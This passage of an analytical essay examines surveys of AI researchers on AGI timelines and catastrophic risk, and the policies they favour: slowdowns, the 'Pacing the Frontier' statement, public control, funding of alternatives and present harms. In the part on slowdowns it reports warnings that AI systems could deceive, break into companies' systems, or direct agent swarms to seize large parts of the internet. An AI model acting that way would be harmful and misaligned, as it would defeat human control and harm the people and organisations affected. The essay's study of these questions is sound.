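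Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates of risk during the study. Three of them said this was because AI risk had started getting attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 presumably made AGI look closer to many people, but the reaction to it also made these three think a good outcome was more likely.

The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed about risk, so the study can't show how closely the two beliefs go together among researchers in general. It does show that a person can hold one without the other, even after spending weeks on the question.

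### Does one belief cause the other?

In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 68 of the 103 respondents said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. About 65 thought it very plausible (30.4 percent) or somewhat plausible (33.3 percent) that recursive self-improvement would become a major risk within five years. One can learn little from these totals alone about whether respondents who held the first view were more likely to hold the second.

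We can't tell from these totals how many people both expected AGI soon and saw the risk. If all 65 who saw the risk were among the 68 who expected AGI soon, then nearly everyone who expected AGI soon saw the risk, and nobody else did. But the totals would be the same if all 35 of the other respondents saw the risk and only 30 of the 68 did. Those who expected AGI soon would then be the less worried group.

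Even a firm correlation would have several possible explanations. Expecting AGI may make people worry, as the formula suggests. Worry may also lead people to expect AGI, since those who fear it will follow each new model closely and remember the impressive results. Careers may affect beliefs too, because people who have built careers on AI safety have a reason to believe that AGI is near, and people who sell AI have a reason to believe that it's safe.

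Both beliefs may instead come from a researcher's peers. If everyone in a student's group expects AGI in five years and fears it, the student will probably adopt both views without deriving either from the other. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group they studied was whether its members' own peers would change their minds. They think this is mostly because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, and less because people want to fit in. In either case, beliefs that spread among the same peers will be correlated.

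A good experiment would change people's expectations about AGI and measure whether their worry about AI changes too. Field tried something similar by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four passages and then having them rate the statements again. One passage came from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes AGI arriving within a few years. Another was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If expecting AGI soon causes worry, readers of Aschenbrenner should have become more worried than readers of the magazine article.

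There was no significant difference. But only 87 people continued after the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. It's also unclear whether the Aschenbrenner passage convinced anyone that AGI was near. Some respondents dismissed their reading for extrapolating from trend lines.

In a larger version, half the participants could see strong evidence of recent progress in AI and the other half something neutral, before everyone estimates all the parts of the formula. Each half would need about 800 people to give a good chance of detecting a rise from 38 to 45 percent in the share who put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. AI Impacts has had enough respondents for that. If the evidence raised participants' estimates of the chance of AGI and of total risk, but not of how dangerous AGI would be, the formula would be a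 good description of how researchers think. If it left their estimates of total risk unchanged, the correlation would need another explanation.

Following the same people over several years would help show whether friends and colleagues influence how worried they are. If students become more worried only after they join a worried group, the group is probably responsible, whereas students who were already worried when they applied probably chose the group for that reason.

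The anonymised answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey are public and may allow an easier test. The survey randomly assigned some respondents to name years for HLMI and others to estimate probabilities, and those who named years put HLMI 17 years earlier. If the questions about risk came later in the survey, one could check whether the respondents who named years also gave higher probabilities of catastrophe. Finding no difference wouldn't prove much, because the question format may have changed only what people wrote down and not what they believed. A clear difference would be strong evidence that thinking of AGI as close makes researchers more afraid of it.

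## What do researchers conclude should be done?

Two researchers can agree that LLMs will never become AGI and still want opposite policies. One may see nothing urgent to regulate, while the other fears what will happen when somebody finds a better method. People who expect AGI also disagree about whether to hurry or slow down. In a 2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who called AGI inevitable were much more likely than others to want AI developed as fast as possible. Among all respondents, four in ten disagreed with that goal and 29 percent agreed (Tech Brew, 2025).

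### What AAAI's respondents wanted

AAAI asked its survey respondents whether scaling would produce AGI and what should be done about AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues quote the finding that 77 percent prioritized "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over "the direct pursuit of AGI", which the other 23 percent preferred.

The choice was lopsided, because hardly anyone would argue for an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits. A researcher who wants AGI, but only once it's safe, could easily have joined the 77 percent, so the answer doesn't show that researchers reject AGI as a goal. The AAAI panel itself said the ambitions behind AGI have "inspired many fundamental advances", as quoted in TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough*.

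According to The Decoder, 82 percent of respondents thought that AGI developed by a private company should be under public control. Public control could mean anything from licences and inspections to state ownership. The question was also about what should happen if someone builds AGI, so a researcher who thinks AGI is centuries away could still have agreed.

The Decoder also reports that 70 percent of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes a stricter proposal, a halt until people have methods for fully controlling AGI. Someone who opposed that halt might well support a pause until a system passed certain tests. RTInsights adds that some respondents thought nobody could enforce a halt, so the 70 percent probably include people who would like one but don't think it would work.

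Researchers who doubted scaling did not all take the same position on a halt. If 100 people had answered both questions in these proportions, 76 would have doubted that scaling could produce AGI and 70 would have opposed a halt, so at least 46 would have done both. Only 24 would not have doubted scaling, so at least six of the 30 who did not oppose a halt would have doubted it. By the same arithmetic, at least 58 would have doubted scaling and still wanted public control of AGI.

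Stuart Russell combines these views. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, he said that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive", and that companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. Yet he also co-chaired the AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety, which treats the danger of more capable systems as very serious. Its warnings do not depend on those systems being LLMs. The chapter quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that we should expect machines "to take control". It also repeats Russell's worry about badly specified objectives, and argues that people would be unable to stop an advanced AI from pursuing them.

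### Calls to slow down

Calls for restraint vary greatly in strictness. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and many others called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). They wanted the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

In July 2026, AI company staff made a more modest request in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies signed it, according to Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed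 to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to be able to slow AI development later if necessary, but didn't ask for a pause or for slower work on current models.

The signatories' premise was that AI may soon automate much of AI research, which would set off recursive self-improvement. They said it was hard to predict how much faster progress would become, but saw a real risk that it would outpace people's ability to understand or control the results.

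Safety testing could fall behind if AI development speeds up. Suppose a safety team needs six months to test each new generation of models, and a new generation arrives every year. If development becomes twice as fast and testing doesn't, the team only just keeps up. If development becomes four times as fast, a new generation arrives every three months, and the backlog grows by one untested generation every six months. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams already "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". Using AI to speed up testing would help only if people could trust AI systems to test one another.

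The signatories turned to governments because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for governments. Some signatories worried that the eventual rules would favour a few large companies. The statement didn't specify the mechanisms, which probably made it easier to sign. The difficult part will be checking that rivals, including those abroad, have slowed down too.

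The number of signatures shows that the concern extends well beyond a few campaigners, but not how common it is, because there is no count of those who read the statement and declined to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it, so employees who signed weren't defying their employers.

Amodei went further in an essay published on 12 September, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. He argued that developers should slow improvements in the most advanced models when safeguards can't keep up. He had seen little sense in similar proposals in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, but he now called the situation "totally different". He thought an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk if developers spent it on security, testing and research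 into how models work and how to align them with human intentions.

Amodei also warned in his essay that, without enough safeguards, AI could within six to 12 months become able to direct swarms of agents that could take control of large parts of the internet. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with the essay, and Altman accepted its proposal to give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Demis Hassabis also supported Amodei and linked the essay to his own plan for an industry-wide body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

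Some researchers thought their employers were doing too little. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that it and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Another employee, Jon Benton, who had left shortly before, accused AI companies of underinvesting in safety. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Coxon said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed him. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind expressed a similar fear, calling his own estimate of the chance of extinction "ridiculously high".

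People who resign in protest give up an income, which is a reason to take them seriously. Their resignations show how strongly some insiders feel. They are very weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks, though, because employees who think their company is doing fine don't resign in protest.

It's also unclear whether agreement among rival companies will change what they do. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, told Homeland Security Newswire's source that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Each company can want everyone to slow down and still prefer to continue if the others continue.

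Outside the companies, the best recent evidence is the small Cybernews poll of October 2026. Playtech reports that 39.2 percent of respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, 15.7 percent wanted to suspend it temporarily, and 25.5 percent wanted to keep the current pace. These are 40, 16 and 26 of the 102 respondents. In total, 56 people (55 percent) wanted to slow or suspend development, but that is too close to half for such a small poll to establish a majority.

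Most of the 56 were probably worried mainly about something other than machines escaping human control. Only about 21 respondents named AI systems with unintended goals as the biggest danger of the next ten years, so at least 35 of the 56 gave a different answer. Respondents most often chose misuse by people (37.9 percent) and effects on society such as economic disruption and concentration of power (28.2 percent). A slowdown might help with these too, by giving banks time to improve their defences against fraud or governments time to prepare for unemployment.

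The poll is consistent with AAAI's finding that 70 percent opposed a halt, because slowing down is a much milder measure and only about one in six of the Cybernews respondents chose a suspension. The 2026 respondents had also seen AI agents break into real companies' systems, which AAAI's respondents had not.

### Where the research money should go

If LLMs can't reach AGI, someone who wants AGI should spend more on other methods. Yann LeCun and François Chollet have both drawn this conclusion and founded companies to act on it. Chollet said that progress toward AGI had lost years, partly because excitement about LLMs drew attention away from other ideas and partly because companies followed OpenAI's example in keeping research secret. More funding for other methods would address the first problem, but the second would require companies to start publishing their methods again.

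Jensen and colleagues argue for a balance between exploiting the current method and exploring others. They point out that every earlier approach to AI seemed to be the last one needed until a newer one replaced it. Successors are hard to recognise in advance, because a method's early supporters emphasise what it can do, and other researchers are too busy using it to ask what comes next. They say US federal funding supported alternatives long before anyone could tell which would succeed. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, similarly told IBM that the field should be integrating different approaches, "not just making models bigger".

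This argument holds even if LLMs could lead to AGI. Suppose a funder thinks there is an 80 percent chance that LLMs are the best route. If others already spend $100 billion a year on LLMs and $1 billion on everything else, another $100 million would increase spending on LLMs by 0.1 percent and spending on the alternatives by 10 percent. The funder might reasonably choose the alternatives despite thinking LLMs are probably the best route. The argument against this would be that nobody has an alternative good enough to make use of the money.

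A researcher who thinks that LLMs lack one essential ingredient for AGI, and that AGI would be dangerous, has a reason not to look for that ingredient. LeCun can recommend looking for it because he also thinks people could control the result. Funders therefore can't decide what research to pay for from the technical claim alone.

Some of the directions that Jensen and colleagues describe would suit people who don't want AGI. In human-centred AI, developers would design systems from the start to work with people and understand social situations, aiming to extend human abilities instead of replacing them. Neuromorphic computing uses hardware that imitates nerve tissue and needs much less power, which would be useful in small devices whether or not it led to more general intelligence.

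### Present harms and future ones

Other critics of LLMs want to redirect attention, more than money, toward the harm companies are already doing. In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues warned about the energy that large models use, the prejudices they absorb from web text, and readers who mistake fluent output for understanding. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The four replied that imagined futures distracted from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose how they build their systems and hold them responsible for the results.

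Bender and LeCun share a low opinion of LLMs but recommend nearly opposite policies. LeCun has argued that governments should regulate products that use AI and leave research alone. Bender and Gebru think companies need much closer supervision because their systems are unreliable and already in use.

Many researchers share the concern about present harms. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing about AI most worried them, 10.6 percent mentioned malicious use, 9.9 percent misuse, 8.8 percent misinformation and 7.1 percent jobs. Only 3.4 percent mentioned existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers and researchers should concentrate on problems that already concern the public, instead of speculating about future ones.

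The 3.4 percent somewhat understates concern about extreme outcomes. Respondents had to name their greatest worry, so the figure leaves out anyone who put human extinction second. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent), "advanced AI" (2.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately. Even if no answer fell into more than one category, the four categories would add up to only about 10 percent.

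Large-scale harm doesn't require AGI, though the dispute can make it seem as if it does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) argues that the risks don't depend on any single milestone. AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety describes a program that was meant to avoid designing toxic molecules. The program couldn't hold a conversation, let alone match a person at most tasks, but when researchers reversed one sign in its scoring to reward toxicity, it generated highly toxic compounds.

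Language researchers made a similar distinction in the 2022 metasurvey. About 42 percent denied that AGI should be a priority for their field, but more than half of that group, or 23 percent of the total, thought automation could plausibly bring revolutionary change to society this century. These researchers can support preparing for mass unemployment without having an opinion on whether LLMs lead to AGI.

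In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments that partly test Bender and Gebru's charge of distraction. The experiments involved a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

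This is good evidence that members of the public can worry about both. It doesn't show whether work on one problem takes limited research money or parliamentary time away from the other. In AAAI's survey, 58 percent of those who answered the ethics questions were concerned about a lack of resources for AI ethics research, though the shortage could have many causes besides talk of extinction.

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues offers a little evidence about researchers themselves. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent versus 1 percent). They were also more likely to name privacy, a present harm (5 percent versus 2 percent), and less likely to name hype (2 percent versus 10 percent). Expecting AGI evidently doesn't stop researchers from caring about privacy, although the same may not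 be true of other issues.

AAAI's chapter criticizes as misleading the usual division between "ethics" researchers, who study present harms, and "safety" researchers, who study future ones. Both groups have long campaigned against autonomous weapons. About 56 percent of respondents to the ethics questions wanted the two groups to coordinate more.

### Which recommendations depend on language models?

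Some of these proposals would make little sense if LLMs couldn't lead to AGI, while others would hardly change.

| Recommendation | If LLMs can't reach AGI |
|---|---|
| Shift research money to other methods | Stronger for people who want AGI |
| Study the inner workings and written reasoning of LLMs | Less useful for controlling AGI, still useful for controlling LLMs |
| Prepare ways to slow automated AI research | Depends on whether LLMs can do AI research |
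| Slow the most advanced models now | Depends on how dangerous such models can become without being AGI |
| Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe | Less urgent, otherwise the same |
| Put privately built AGI under public control | Less urgent, otherwise the same |
| Test and audit powerful models before release | The same |
| Act against fraud, disinformation and misuse of data | The same |

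"Pacing the Frontier" relies on a premise about AI research, which is only one kind of work, so an LLM-based system could satisfy it and still be unable to do much of what AGI would require. Someone among the 76 percent who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI could sign without contradicting themselves if they thought LLM agents might discover the missing method. A researcher who thinks LLMs can't produce new ideas would have much less reason to sign. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2 percent said that AI could already improve itself with little human involvement and another 21.4 percent expected this within two years, so nearly half accepted something close to the premise.

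Even if preparing for AGI is less urgent, governments can't necessarily wait until they are sure it is coming. Suppose an international inspection system would take five years to set up, and a researcher sees a 20 percent chance that current methods will produce AGI in that time. If governments start only when AGI arrives, she would expect the same 20 percent chance that it arrives with no inspections in place. Whether that risk justifies the cost of starting early depends on how dangerous she thinks AGI would be, which is a separate question from whether LLMs will lead to it.

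Testing and auditing have the broadest support, at least among specialists. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. GovAI's *New Survey* reports that 98 percent agreed that companies trying to build AGI should assess risks before releasing a model, let outsiders audit it, and have people deliberately try to make it misbehave. The organisers had chosen experts in AGI safety and governance, so such strong agreement isn't surprising. But O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a much wider group, and two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects.
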